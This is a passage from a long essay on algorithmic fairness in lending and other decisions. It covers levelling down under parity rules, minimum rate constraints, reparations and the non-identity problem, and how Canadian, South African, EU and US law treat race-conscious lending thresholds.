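Universities usually reject an applicant because someone else gets the place. A lender that refuses Ruth to hold down an average may not lend the money to anyone in group B. Dworkin's reply therefore works well for kidneys and law school places, but it works for loans only if the lender's funds are limited and another applicant gets the money. It also works better for rules announced in advance. If the lender advertised a threshold of 80 and Ruth spent two years paying off debts to reach it, she can fairly complain that the lender broke its promise, whatever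 the merits of the new rule.

### Losses that help nobody

Parfit gave the name "Levelling Down Objection" to a more general problem for people who think inequality is bad in itself, whom he calls telic egalitarians. If they are right, removing an inequality is always an improvement in one respect, however it happens. Many people find this absurd, because it implies that a disaster that destroyed the extra wealth of the rich and gave nothing to the poor would be welcome in that respect. So would blinding everyone who can see, even if it did nothing for the blind.

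Egalitarians often answer that equality is one value among several, and that levelling down is always worse on balance. Parfit (2012) replied that a moral theory can give the right verdict and still be wrong about what counts in favour of an outcome. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, resists the objection itself. The objection depends on the assumption that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. He thinks this assumption fails in other cases, notably when our choices affect who will be born.

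Parfit describes how egalitarians can avoid the objection. Those he calls deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality because people have a claim to it, not because inequality makes the world worse. They can hold that the worse off have a claim to be raised to others' level, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs. Most supporters of substantive equality would presumably accept this. But a formula that contains only the difference between two groups cannot express that distinction, so a limit on the score gap can lead a lender to refuse people like Ruth.

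*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates the same problem in parity rules with software that predicts lung cancer. To add invented numbers to the example, suppose 100 Black patients and 100 white patients will develop the disease, and the software flags 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the software catches 70 of them, but lowering it further would produce too many false alarms. The software still breaks a rule requiring equal true positive rates, and the easiest way to meet that rule is to raise the threshold for white patients until the software catches only 70 of them too. Ten more white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient is better off.

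A parity rule fixes the difference between groups' rates but not the rates themselves. A system can satisfy it by flagging everybody or nobody. Developers usually choose the most accurate system that meets the rule. Changing the predictions the software is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of those. The most accurate way to meet the rule is therefore to raise one group's rate and lower the other's.

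Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Developers often report only the remaining difference between groups, which hides who was made worse off. In a study that Mittelstadt and colleagues cite, Dominik Zietlow and co-authors found that most fairness methods in computer vision lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

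A policy can help one group and needlessly harm another. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) estimates how time in jail would change if COMPAS scores were a point lower for Black defendants and a point higher for white defendants. The estimated average stay fell from 53 to 49 days for Black defendants and rose from 29 to 37 days for white defendants. The gap roughly halved, but about two-thirds of the reduction came from keeping white defendants in jail longer. Lowering only the Black defendants' scores would have narrowed the gap less, but would not have lengthened anyone's detention.

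Levelling down is sometimes defensible. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. Both withdrew a service from everyone, but Benton County was pressing the state to extend marriage to same-sex couples, and gay and lesbian residents understood it that way, while Jackson was preserving a racial hierarchy. Mittelstadt and colleagues think a developer could likewise withhold good performance from a favoured group to force a company to improve its product. They doubt that this explains much of the levelling down in machine learning, because most of it is unintentional.

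They propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group to reach a set level rather than requiring equal rates. The hospital could demand that the software catch at least 70 per cent of future cancers in each group, which would leave the rate for white patients at 80 per cent. In a test on census data, as they gradually raised the minimum selection rate, the women's rate rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. Ordinary parity had equalised the rates partly by lowering the men's. For the same degree of equality, the minimum usually reduced accuracy more than parity did. These results come from the data used to fit the models, so they illustrate how the method works but don't show how well it would predict for new people.

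A minimum rate would help Ruth, but it might not narrow the gap. In the earlier lending example, requiring a 50 per cent approval rate in each group would give group B extra loans without taking any from group A, but the score gap would grow from 7.5 to 9.0. A growing gap matters most when the groups compete for the same things. If both are bidding for houses in one town, group A's gains can push prices above what group B can afford, and holding group A back would then benefit group B.

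The right minimum also depends on the decision. A minimum approval rate could push a lender into making loans that borrowers cannot repay, so a minimum true positive rate would be safer. For kidney transplants, supply limits how high the minimum can be. If there are enough kidneys for 30 per cent of candidates, the minimum for every group cannot exceed 30 per cent, and setting it at 30 per cent would mean giving fewer kidneys to any group above that rate.

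Seth Lazar and Jake Stone proposed a standard that allows such transfers. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, summarise it as a requirement to improve a system's performance for disadvantaged groups until any further improvement would cause a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. The standard rules out losses that help nobody, but someone still has to decide when a loss is disproportionate.

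### People who would not otherwise exist

A policy that changes where people live and work also changes whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, so after a few generations a large policy may have produced an almost entirely different population. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. People who would never have existed without a policy cannot say it left them worse off, provided their lives are worth living.

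A lender planning ten years ahead can mostly ignore this problem, because nearly all its future applicants are already alive. The problem is more serious for old wrongs. Suppose a bank refused Samuel a mortgage in 1935 because of his race, so he moved to another city, where he met his wife. Their daughter Clara was born in 1940. Clara cannot say the refusal made her worse off, because without it she would not have been born.

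Andrew I. Cohen explains in *Compensation for Historic Injustices* (2009) how Bernard Boxill and George Sher independently answered this. They argue that a wrongdoer owes its victim reparation and commits a further wrong by failing to provide it. In 1941 the bank still owed Samuel compensation. Clara was already alive, so paying him then could not have affected whether she existed, but it could have given her a better childhood. The bank therefore harmed her by not paying. If it fails to compensate Clara too, it may later harm her son in the same way.

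The argument needs another step, because the bank owed the money to Samuel, not to Clara. One could say that parents owe their children support, so anyone who withholds a parent's money also withholds the child's support. The claims may also shrink with each generation. If the bank owed Samuel $30,000 and he would have spent a fifth of it on Clara, her loss is $6,000. At the same rate, her son's loss is $1,200, before interest.

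The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the harm argument for reparations from the inheritance argument. Under the inheritance argument, Clara does not need to show that anyone harmed her. If the bank still owed Samuel money when he died, his heirs inherited the debt as they would any other property. This avoids the non-identity problem. But in *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations*, Stephen Kershnar objects that the existence and size of such a debt are too doubtful in the case of slavery, that some sums would have to be deducted, and that it is unclear who owes it now. These objections are weaker against a bank that still exists and still has Samuel's file.

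The kidney list case requires neither argument, because the patients who lost waiting time are still alive. Evanston's housing programme includes former residents, who can claim for themselves, and descendants, who need one of these arguments.

A different reply is that the wronged party is a group, which can outlive its members. An American Indian nation can hold land and make treaties, so a theft can leave it poorer than it would otherwise have been, regardless of who belongs to it now. This reply works less well for people who merely share a trait, such as applicants with low credit scores, who cannot be owed a debt as a group. Black Americans are a harder case because they have shared institutions and a shared history but no single body that can accept a payment or settle a claim.

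*Why the Comparative Utility Argument is a Red Herring* warns against confusing the non-identity problem with the bolder claim that slavery made the descendants of slaves better off. Many answers to the non-identity problem do not refute that claim, but even if slavery had benefited Clara, the benefit would not cancel a debt she inherited.

Policies for the future need a weaker reason than reparations do. A legislature may hope that group B will be better off in 2100, even if no particular person will be better off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. Parfit's claim is enough to justify a policy of substantive equality, because it gives us a reason to improve future lives that doesn't depend on a debt to anyone. It also supports Temkin's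 point, because anyone who accepts it already believes that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody, and so cannot assume the opposite when arguing against egalitarians.

### An average and its members

A group's average score can rise while some of its members fall further behind. Suppose group B has ten members, four with a score of 40 and six with a score of 70, for an average of 58. A lender helps the six reach 80, while the other four turn to expensive credit and fall to 35. The average rises to 62, which looks like progress towards group A, even though the worst-off members have lost five points.

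Changes in membership can also shift the average. If the four low scorers stop applying for credit and drop out of the lender's records, group B's average rises from 58 to 70 without anyone's score improving. Conversely, if five immigrants with short credit histories and scores of 45 join ten people with scores of 60, the average falls to 55, and a lender could break a gap limit without having harmed anyone. A regulator could avoid both errors by following the same people over time, including those who leave.

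Kasy and Abebe give an example with eight workers in which a rule of fairness between groups increases inequality overall. The workers in group A would produce 0, 1, 2 and 3, and those in group B would produce 1, 1, 2 and 2. Each costs 0.7 to employ, so the employer hires the seven who would produce at least 1. Those hired produce 2 on average in group A and 1.5 in group B.

A reform then requires these averages to be equal. The employer complies by dismissing the two members of group B who produce 1, at a loss of 0.6. Nobody is hired, and the variance of all eight workers' outcomes rises from about 1.2 to 1.6. Hiring the remaining member of group A would also have met the rule, by making both averages 1.5, but the employer would have lost 0.7.

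Defenders of group measures can reply that discrimination is often visible only in group data. A refused applicant rarely knows whether race played a part, but a comparison of thousands of applications may reveal it. Stereotypes also affect group members who are doing well, so a wealthy Black applicant has an interest in how lenders see Black applicants in general. These are good reasons to measure group differences, but they give less support to making the group average the target.

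Institutions often cannot direct help to only the group they want to help. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) describes a hiring committee that wants more women to apply and can choose which career fairs to attend. Each fair reaches both women and men, so the committee must estimate how a booth there would affect each group. The paper's case study of funding for New York City's public schools is similar, because money for a school reaches every kind of pupil in it. Funding whole schools weakens complaints like Ruth's, since the programme excludes nobody at a funded school, but it also leaves out members of the disadvantaged group at other schools.

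### How long a temporary inequality may last

Many policies that aim at future equality accept unequal treatment in the meantime. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) cite a survey which found that research on learning systems often treats fairness as a goal for the last step, whereas they want to account for it at every step. An applicant refused at the third step does not benefit from equality at the fiftieth. In one earlier study they cite, lending that experimented with uncertain applicants did not overtake ordinary lending until the fiftieth step. If each step lasted three months, as in their own simulations, that would take twelve and a half years.

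The difficulty with fairness at every step is that a lender has to make some uncertain loans to learn who would repay. Lee and colleagues suggest making them where the lender knows least. Let p be an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, Δ the margin of error and τ the threshold. The lender approves the applicant if

p + Δ > τ

Suppose the threshold is 0.80. The bank refuses an applicant from a group it knows well, whose estimate is 0.77 with a margin of 0.02. It approves an applicant from a group it has long excluded, whose estimate is 0.74 with a margin of 0.10. The rule doesn't mention either group. Its effect also fades as the bank gathers data, because the margin shrinks. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many loans.

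This puts the initial cost of learning on the lender instead of on applicants like Ruth, but some of it still falls on the people the policy is meant to include. The second applicant's true chance of repaying might be 0.64, and a default would damage her record.

Lee and colleagues compared several approaches on simulated loans over ten quarters. The best one also counted the profit a lender misses by refusing people. With moderate bias in the data, it reduced differences between groups with little or no loss of profit. But none of the methods requires fairness at each step, and Lee and colleagues only measured it each quarter. Their formula for training the best method credits the lender with the expected profit on people it refuses, whereas their earlier definition counts refusing a good borrower as a loss, so the result is worth checking before anyone relies on it.

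Even with a fixed end date, someone has to decide how much weight to give later benefits against present losses. Suppose that under a policy, current applicants lose 100 units a year for five years, and later applicants then gain 60 units a year indefinitely.

| Annual discount on later benefits | When total benefits exceed total losses |
|---|---|
| None | Year 14 |
| 5% | Year 18 |
| 10% | Never |

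Setting the discount factor γ in the formula for returns involves the same kind of choice. A discount is reasonable if forecasts become less reliable with time, or if the benefits are money that the recipients could have invested. It is harder to justify as a preference for people who apply sooner, a kind of preference that Parfit and other philosophers rejected. But a discount of zero doesn't make the exchange fair either. The policy resembles an investment if the person who bears a loss now recovers it in year 14, but if the gains go to someone else, the total doesn't show that the first person was never compensated.

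When a programme should end depends on its purpose. A substantive equality programme has reason to continue while the gap persists and to resume if it returns. A reparation programme should end once it has provided the redress owed, even if a gap remains, or earlier if Waldron is right that changed circumstances can extinguish the claim.

David Miller (2024), in *Compensation for Historic Injustice*, asks whether the amount a state owes victims of injustice should depend on how they responded to it. Suppose a bank wrongly refused loans to two families in 1960. One borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate and bought a house, while the other gave up and has far less wealth today. Paying each family its full loss would give more to the one that gave up. That could seem unfair to the first family, but the second may have had good reason to expect every other bank to refuse it too.

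Whatever test is used to decide when the repair is complete, it is safer to set it in advance and have an outside body apply it, because the institution that pays has an interest in ending the repair early and the people who run the programme may have an interest in never ending it.

### Correcting a gap one did not cause

Parfit asks us to imagine that we are about to hand out equal shares of some resource when a gust of wind blows it from our hands and scatters it unequally. Whether we should collect it and start again depends on why we meant to share it equally. If the aim was to avoid favouritism, there is nothing to correct, because nobody chose who got more. If we think unequal shares are bad in themselves, we have a reason to redistribute, whatever caused them. A lender whose applicants had unequal schooling could claim to be in the same position as the person whose shares the wind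 scattered.

Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist, argued that people can be responsible for a harm they did not cause in the ordinary sense. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy can't afford to live near her job, and when she finds somewhere farther away, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have. Nobody treats her badly or breaks a rule, but she faces homelessness.

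Under Young's *social connection model*, everyone who takes part in the processes behind such injustices shares responsibility for changing them. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not imply blame. How much someone should do depends on their power over the processes, how much they benefit, their interest in change, and their ability to act with others. A large bank has a lot of power and belongs to trade associations through which it could act with others.

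Young thought people could meet this kind of responsibility only by acting together, so the bank doesn't have to close the score gap through its own loans. It might work with its competitors to make credit scores count regular rent payments, or support a law that applies to them all.

Others, including defenders of equal allocation, argue that governments should correct inherited gaps through taxation and public policy. A bank that does this alone passes the cost to its customers and shareholders, and may lose business to competitors that do nothing. A government can spread the cost more widely and according to people's means. In the earlier lending example, the lender loses 0.125 on a loan to someone with a score of 55. A public subsidy of that amount for each such loan would let it lend to everyone in group B without giving up profit, and Ruth would keep her loan. The subsidy would cost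 0.05 per applicant across both groups. The gap would still grow to 8.5, so the government would also need to take other measures.

Taxpayers can also say they did nothing wrong. *Reparations* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes the economist Walter E. Williams, who asked why people who immigrated after slavery should pay for it. In *Some Reflections on Reparations* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Jason Cohen places the duty of repair on the US government. Taxpayers would then fund repair as they fund soldiers' pay and other ordinary public obligations. New citizens already help repay money that the government borrowed before they arrived.

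Boxill replies that innocent people sometimes have to give things back. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, explains his example of Harry, who innocently ends up with a stolen bicycle and must still return it. This is convincing for identifiable property, but less so for a recent immigrant who holds no such property. Cohen's argument covers the immigrant better, because it depends on citizenship and not on having benefited.

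Young and the defenders of public policy both want collective action, but they disagree about what a bank should do if the legislature does nothing. Young would expect the bank to press for change. In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that a responsibility is too easy to put off if nobody can be blamed for neglecting it. Her objection seems right. A bank that has lobbied against every reform for twenty years has a much weaker case for leaving the gap to the government.

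A more limited duty is to avoid adding to the damage. Deborah Hellman argues that relying on evidence that reflects an earlier injustice can compound that injustice. Loi and colleagues think this condemns too much, because it would make a recording of a robbery in a neighbourhood impoverished by segregation as suspect as software that sends police there because of old crime figures. They propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative if the injustice had never happened. The recording would still be informative, but the old crime figures might not be. They recommend more caution with evidence that fails this test, especially when the decision punishes people.

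In lending, the test would allow a bank to rely on missed payments, which would signal risk in almost any society. It would count against using a postcode that predicts default only because of past segregation. A bank can apply the test alone and at modest cost. But this leaves much of the gap in place, since people may miss payments because an injustice made them poor.

### Who chooses the goal

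An institution's duties also depend on what it is trying to achieve, and Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to decide that. Parity rules usually compare people of equal "merit", which means whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. A profit-seeking employer treats productivity as merit. If it could predict productivity perfectly and hired everyone worth their wage, it would satisfy the usual fairness rules by definition, however unequal the results.

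They illustrate this with COMPAS. Even if the software could perfectly predict who would reoffend, they estimate that Black defendants would still spend 23 days longer in jail on average than white defendants, about the same gap as now. The average stay for all defendants would rise from 44 to 57 days. The estimate assumes that the data include everything that affects both scores and time in jail, but the logical point does not depend on that assumption. A parity rule takes the aim of jailing likely reoffenders as given.

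Kasy and Abebe also propose a way to work out whose interests a set of decisions favours. If a decision costs c and would bring a person a benefit b, selecting that person makes sense as a way to promote welfare only if each unit of benefit to them has a weight ω such that

ω > c / b

For anyone refused, ω must be less than c / b. Suppose an agency gives Ann a training place that costs $3,000 and would raise her earnings by $2,000, but refuses one to Beth, whose earnings would rise by $6,000. The agency is acting as if a dollar for Ann were worth more than $1.50 and a dollar for Beth less than $0.50. It is therefore valuing Ann's gains at least three times as highly as Beth's, perhaps without intending to.

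Bynum and colleagues avoid a conflict between equality and the institution's goal by making it the goal to reduce a disparity. Under their definition, the intervention must do this by improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups, which excludes levelling down. But someone still has to choose which disparity matters. Lee and colleagues let the decision-maker decide which inequalities are unacceptable. Giving a public agency that power is easier to defend than giving it to a bank, because voters can change the agency's goals.

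The choice can also be made outside the software. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that we have to judge such systems within the organisations and politics around them, because their statistical properties often have little clear connection to what happens to people. For example, the weights in a training agency's software matter less to Beth than the decision to fund places for only half the people who would benefit. An auditor who calculated only the software's implied weights would miss that decision, because the formula takes the cost and number of places as given.

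## What the law permits and the public accepts

The law may forbid a decision-maker from trying to close a gap or repair a wrong, even when it has good reasons to do so. Suppose a bank normally requires a score of 60 but accepts 55 from members of a group that banks refused to serve for decades. In the earlier lending example, borrowers at 55 could expect their scores to rise, so these loans would help them on average. Courts in Canada and South Africa would probably allow the lower threshold. American regulators now forbid it if the group is defined by race and the bank is for-profit. European law is somewhere in between.

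### Remedies as part of equality

Section 15(1) of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees equality without discrimination. Section 15(2) says this guarantee does not rule out programmes meant to improve the conditions of disadvantaged people. The Supreme Court of Canada explained how the two provisions fit together in *R v Kapp* (2008), after the government gave three Aboriginal bands the exclusive right to fish for salmon at the mouth of the Fraser River for 24 hours and other commercial fishers objected. The court held that a programme does not discriminate if it has a genuine remedial purpose and targets a disadvantaged group that the Charter protects. The government need not prove who caused the disadvantage.

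*Fraser v Canada* (2020) concerned a pension rule that did not mention sex but mostly disadvantaged women. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police let officers share jobs, and most who did were women with young children. Officers who took unpaid leave could buy full pension credit for that time, but job-sharers could not buy it for the hours they gave up. The majority held that this discriminated against women and that no proof of intent to harm them was needed. It did not matter that the women had chosen to share jobs, because unequal responsibility for childcare had shaped the choice.

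After *Fraser*, a public lender might have to defend a common threshold that deepens a group's disadvantage. Section 15(2) of the Charter would allow, but not require, the lender to adopt a lower threshold for that group. The Charter binds governments, not private banks. The Canadian Human Rights Act does cover banks, and it also exempts special programmes that reduce a group's disadvantage. The federal government already funds business loans reserved for Black entrepreneurs.

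South Africa's constitution goes further by making measures to advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination a means of achieving equality (section 9(2)). The leading case, *Minister of Finance v Van Heerden* (2004), was about parliamentary pensions. After the first democratic election, in 1994, the pension fund received larger employer contributions for new members of Parliament than for those who had sat under apartheid and already had pension benefits. Van Heerden, a longer-serving member, called this unfair discrimination, and the High Court agreed.

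The Constitutional Court reversed that decision. The High Court had presumed that the scheme was unfair and expected the minister to justify it. Justice Dikgang Moseneke wrote that remedial measures are part of the right to equality, not an exception to it, so a measure that meets the conditions of section 9(2) is not presumed unfair. The measure must target people whom unfair discrimination has disadvantaged, be reasonably likely to advance them, and promote equality in the long run. The last condition excludes measures that do substantial and undue harm to others. Not everyone in the favoured class must have been disadvantaged, and the court accepted that a few of the new members had not suffered under apartheid.

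Both courts use "substantive equality" in roughly the way MacKinnon and Fredman do. The South African test also has a restorative element, because it covers people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. Farmers ruined only by a drought would not qualify. But beneficiaries do not have to prove their own losses, and the people who bear the burden need not have caused those losses.

A South African statute from 2000 extends the permission to private parties, so a bank could probably adopt the lower threshold. The bank could not keep lowering the threshold, because the National Credit Act forbids lending to people who cannot afford to repay. Someone in Ruth's position, refused a loan only to hold down her group's average, could argue that the refusal harmed her unduly. An applicant from group A with a score of 57 would have a weaker case, since the bank would have refused her anyway.

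### Positive action in Europe

European Union law calls such measures positive action, and the Court of Justice worked out their limits mainly in cases about women and public-sector jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred an equally qualified woman wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose a man if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for women. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex.

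By analogy, a bank could more easily use group membership to break a tie than to approve an applicant who scored 55 from one group while refusing one who scored 58 from another. The analogy is imperfect because a loan to one person need not deprive another person of one. The Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services offered to the public, lets member states compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, but a bank that did so without national legislation would be taking a risk.

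Amendments to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, give developers a broader legal basis for processing data about ethnicity and other sensitive traits to detect and reduce bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the conditions in the new Article 4a. The processing must be "strictly necessary", and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose. The developer must also limit re-use, secure the data and delete it after correcting the bias. Developers must meet all of these conditions, according to DLA Piper, another law firm. The main duties for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

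Article 4a permits processing data but does not authorize preferring a group. A bank could use the data to discover that its software underestimates how often group B repays, and then retrain the software. A separate threshold, however, would require the bank to know every applicant's group for as long as the policy lasted, which is hard to reconcile with deleting the data once the bias is gone. It is also unclear whether a score is biased under the Act if it predicts repayment accurately but reflects an old injustice, the case that most concerns defenders of substantive equality and restorative justice.

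### The American rules after 2023

In 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority said that its precedents outside higher education had accepted only two reasons for government to classify people by race. One was to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and the other was to prevent imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. Making up for discrimination by society in general was not enough. The majority also objected that the programmes had no clear end point.

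Separate loan thresholds were legally doubtful even before this ruling. In 2003 the Supreme Court rejected a University of Michigan system that gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 extra points out of 150. Ho and Xiang argued in 2020 that a separate loan threshold is the same kind of adjustment. They also cite a case in which the court forbade a pension plan to charge women more, even though women lived five years longer on average. A lender therefore could not justify separate thresholds merely by showing that they are more accurate because the same score means different things in the two groups.

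The surviving exception for identified discrimination is close to corrective justice because, like Ho and Xiang's narrower duty, it requires a particular wrong and a remedy that fits it. American constitutional law requires evidence of who discriminated and how, whereas Canadian law accepts a group's present disadvantage as enough reason for special treatment.

The Constitution restrains governments, so private lenders answer mainly to statutes. Until recently, regulators read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in the 1970s, as allowing *disparate-impact* claims, which challenge a neutral policy that falls more heavily on one group and has no legitimate justification. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to abandon this form of liability as far as possible. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending,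 removed disparate-impact liability from the rules under the Act.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change on the Act's wording, which does not mention the effects of a lender's practices. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional reports from the time, one of which said courts were free to look at effects. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the Act allows claims based on effects, but it has allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders may still face them.

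The same rule changed special purpose credit programmes, which the Act allows for people who could not otherwise get credit. Previously, a bank could limit such a programme to one racial group if a written plan identified the need. Since 21 July 2026, for-profit lenders may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use religion, age, marital status or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been refused the loan because of that trait. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not affect government and non-profit programmes. The rule also recognises programmes that a court or agency has ordered, so these may still provide redress after a finding of discrimination.

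In August 2026 seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged special purpose credit programmes. Their *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) denies that federal law authorises general remedial "equity" initiatives without specific cases of unlawful discrimination. Place (2026) reported in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that some banks had already closed their programmes.

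Non-profit lenders also face legal risk, because an 1866 law forbids racial discrimination in private contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on that law to block the charitable foundation of the Fearless Fund, an Atlanta investment firm, from awarding $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women.

Two lawsuits challenge the 2026 rule. Fair-housing groups and two companies filed the first in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Written arguments in that case will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from their lawyers, describes the credit programmes as a way to overcome the effects of past and present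 discrimination. The rule remains in force, but the courts may overturn it.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, excluded from "algorithmic discrimination" the use of a system solely to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. This exclusion would protect a bank that used software to find and invite more applicants from group B, but it is much less clear that it would protect a lower threshold for that group. A state definition also cannot authorise what federal law forbids. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. Under Texas's AI law, by contrast, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove an intention to discriminate.

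The table shows how each legal order would apply to the lower threshold for a racial group. Only the American ban on for-profit programmes is explicit. The other entries are inferences, mostly from cases about fishing, pensions and jobs.

| | Public lender | Private bank acting alone | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Probably allowed | Probably allowed as a special programme | The group is disadvantaged and the programme aims to help it |
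| South Africa | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unfair discrimination disadvantaged the group, and others suffer no undue harm |
| European Union | Possible under national law | Doubtful | The measure is proportionate and not an automatic preference |
| United States | Only to remedy identified, unlawful discrimination | Forbidden if the bank operates for profit | Strong evidence of the discrimination |

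An American bank that wants to repair its own wrongs can search its files for the people it refused because of their race and compensate them, which is safer than lowering the threshold for a whole group. Eligibility would depend on what the bank did to each person, so a white applicant it had refused for marrying a Black partner would qualify too. This serves restorative justice better than a lower threshold would, though it does little for substantive equality.

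### Neighbourhood and wealth instead of race

A lender that cannot use race could lower its threshold for people from poor families, or from neighbourhoods that banks once avoided. The more closely these traits track group membership, the less precision the lender loses. Suppose 1,000 people in each group apply, and 400 in group B and 300 in group A have a score of 55. As in the earlier example, a loan raises such a borrower's score by 1 point on average.

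| Who gets the lower threshold | Extra loans in B | Extra loans in A | Share going to B | Gap narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of group B | 400 | 0 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Residents of formerly avoided neighbourhoods | 240 | 90 | 73% | 0.15 |
| People from families with little wealth | 280 | 150 | 65% | 0.13 |
| People who meet both conditions | 180 | 40 | 82% | 0.14 |
| Everyone | 400 | 300 | 57% | 0.10 |

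The neighbourhood rule reaches 60 per cent of the people in group B whom the group rule would help, but it narrows the gap less than 40 per cent as much as the group rule does. Its loans to group A raise that group's average too, which cancels part of the effect. To narrow the gap by a given amount, the lender must make more than twice as many loans under the neighbourhood rule as under the group rule, and these loans lose money on average.

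Whether the 90 loans to group A are a mistake depends on the reason for lending. If the only aim is to narrow the gap between group averages, they count against the neighbourhood rule. A luck egalitarian would welcome loans to people held back by poverty, whatever their race. If the aim is restorative justice, neighbourhood can be a more accurate criterion than race. If banks refused everyone in a district, a white family that lived there has a claim that a recent Black immigrant lacks. The rule would still miss families who moved away and include newcomers who bought cheaply last year. Old deeds and addresses would identify the victims better than race or a current postcode.

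Losses of precision can be large in practice. The University of Michigan told the Supreme Court in the Harvard case that the Black share of its undergraduates had fallen from about 7 per cent in 2006, when the state's voters banned racial preferences, to 4 per cent in 2021, despite years of race-neutral efforts. That comparison does not separate the effect of the ban from that of other changes. In lending, race-conscious programmes also performed better in So and D'Ignazio's models of housing wealth, described earlier. The American community bankers' association, ICBA, also opposed the new limits. In *Agencies rescind SPCP statement* (2026), it takes the view that programmes barred from using race or sex will do less to widen access to credit, but it offers no measurements.

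Blindness to race can also make predictions worse. Ho and Xiang describe a hypothetical technology company that predicts how well applicants will perform from the number of optional computer science courses they took. Minority students took fewer, partly because they felt alienated, and for them the number hardly predicts later performance. Software that ignores group membership gives the courses the same weight for everybody and so rejects strong minority candidates. Taking account of group membership can make the software both fairer and more accurate. Adding family wealth to the blind model would not fix the error, which comes from treating the courses as equally predictive for every group.

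The 2026 lending rule still forbids lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies for a protected trait if they intend to help or harm people because of that trait. A bank could lower its threshold in a poor district to revive the local economy, but the same policy could be illegal if internal emails showed that the bank's purpose was to reach Black borrowers. This gives lenders an incentive not to record their reasons, and a lender that conceals its reasons cannot acknowledge a wrong.

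Courts have been more tolerant of some race-neutral policies. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's policy of reserving places for the best pupils from each middle school, although critics said the school board had designed it to change the racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A lender would be safest with a criterion, such as low family wealth, that it could defend even if the two racial groups were equally well off.

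### What people think of affirmative algorithms

Public opinion is divided, as legal opinion is. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with 1,193 US residents. In one, 598 people read about software that recommends job applicants for interviews, and in the other, 595 read about software that recommends which defendants to release on bail.

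The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four descriptions of the software. The "affirmative" software was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups than similar people from other groups. The "discriminatory" software favoured historically privileged groups in the same way. The "fair" software was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group. The fourth description did not mention groups. Participants then rated how fair and objective they found the software, and how much they trusted and supported it.

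The type of software had a large effect on ratings, accounting for 14 to 19 per cent of the variation in the hiring experiment and 16 to 24 per cent in the bail experiment, after allowing for the other factors. People liked the fair software best in both. In the hiring experiment, they preferred the affirmative software to the discriminatory software, but judged it less fair than software they knew nothing about. In the bail experiment, they rated the affirmative software about as badly as the discriminatory software.

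These averages hide political and racial differences. In the hiring experiment, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative software more. Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals viewed it as favourably as the fair software, while conservatives thought it as unfair as software that favoured the privileged. The bail experiment found no significant political difference of this kind, but participants who were not white rated the affirmative software higher on all four measures than white participants did. Gender made no significant difference in either experiment. The political and racial differences accounted for 2 to 3 per cent of the variation, much less than the type of software did.

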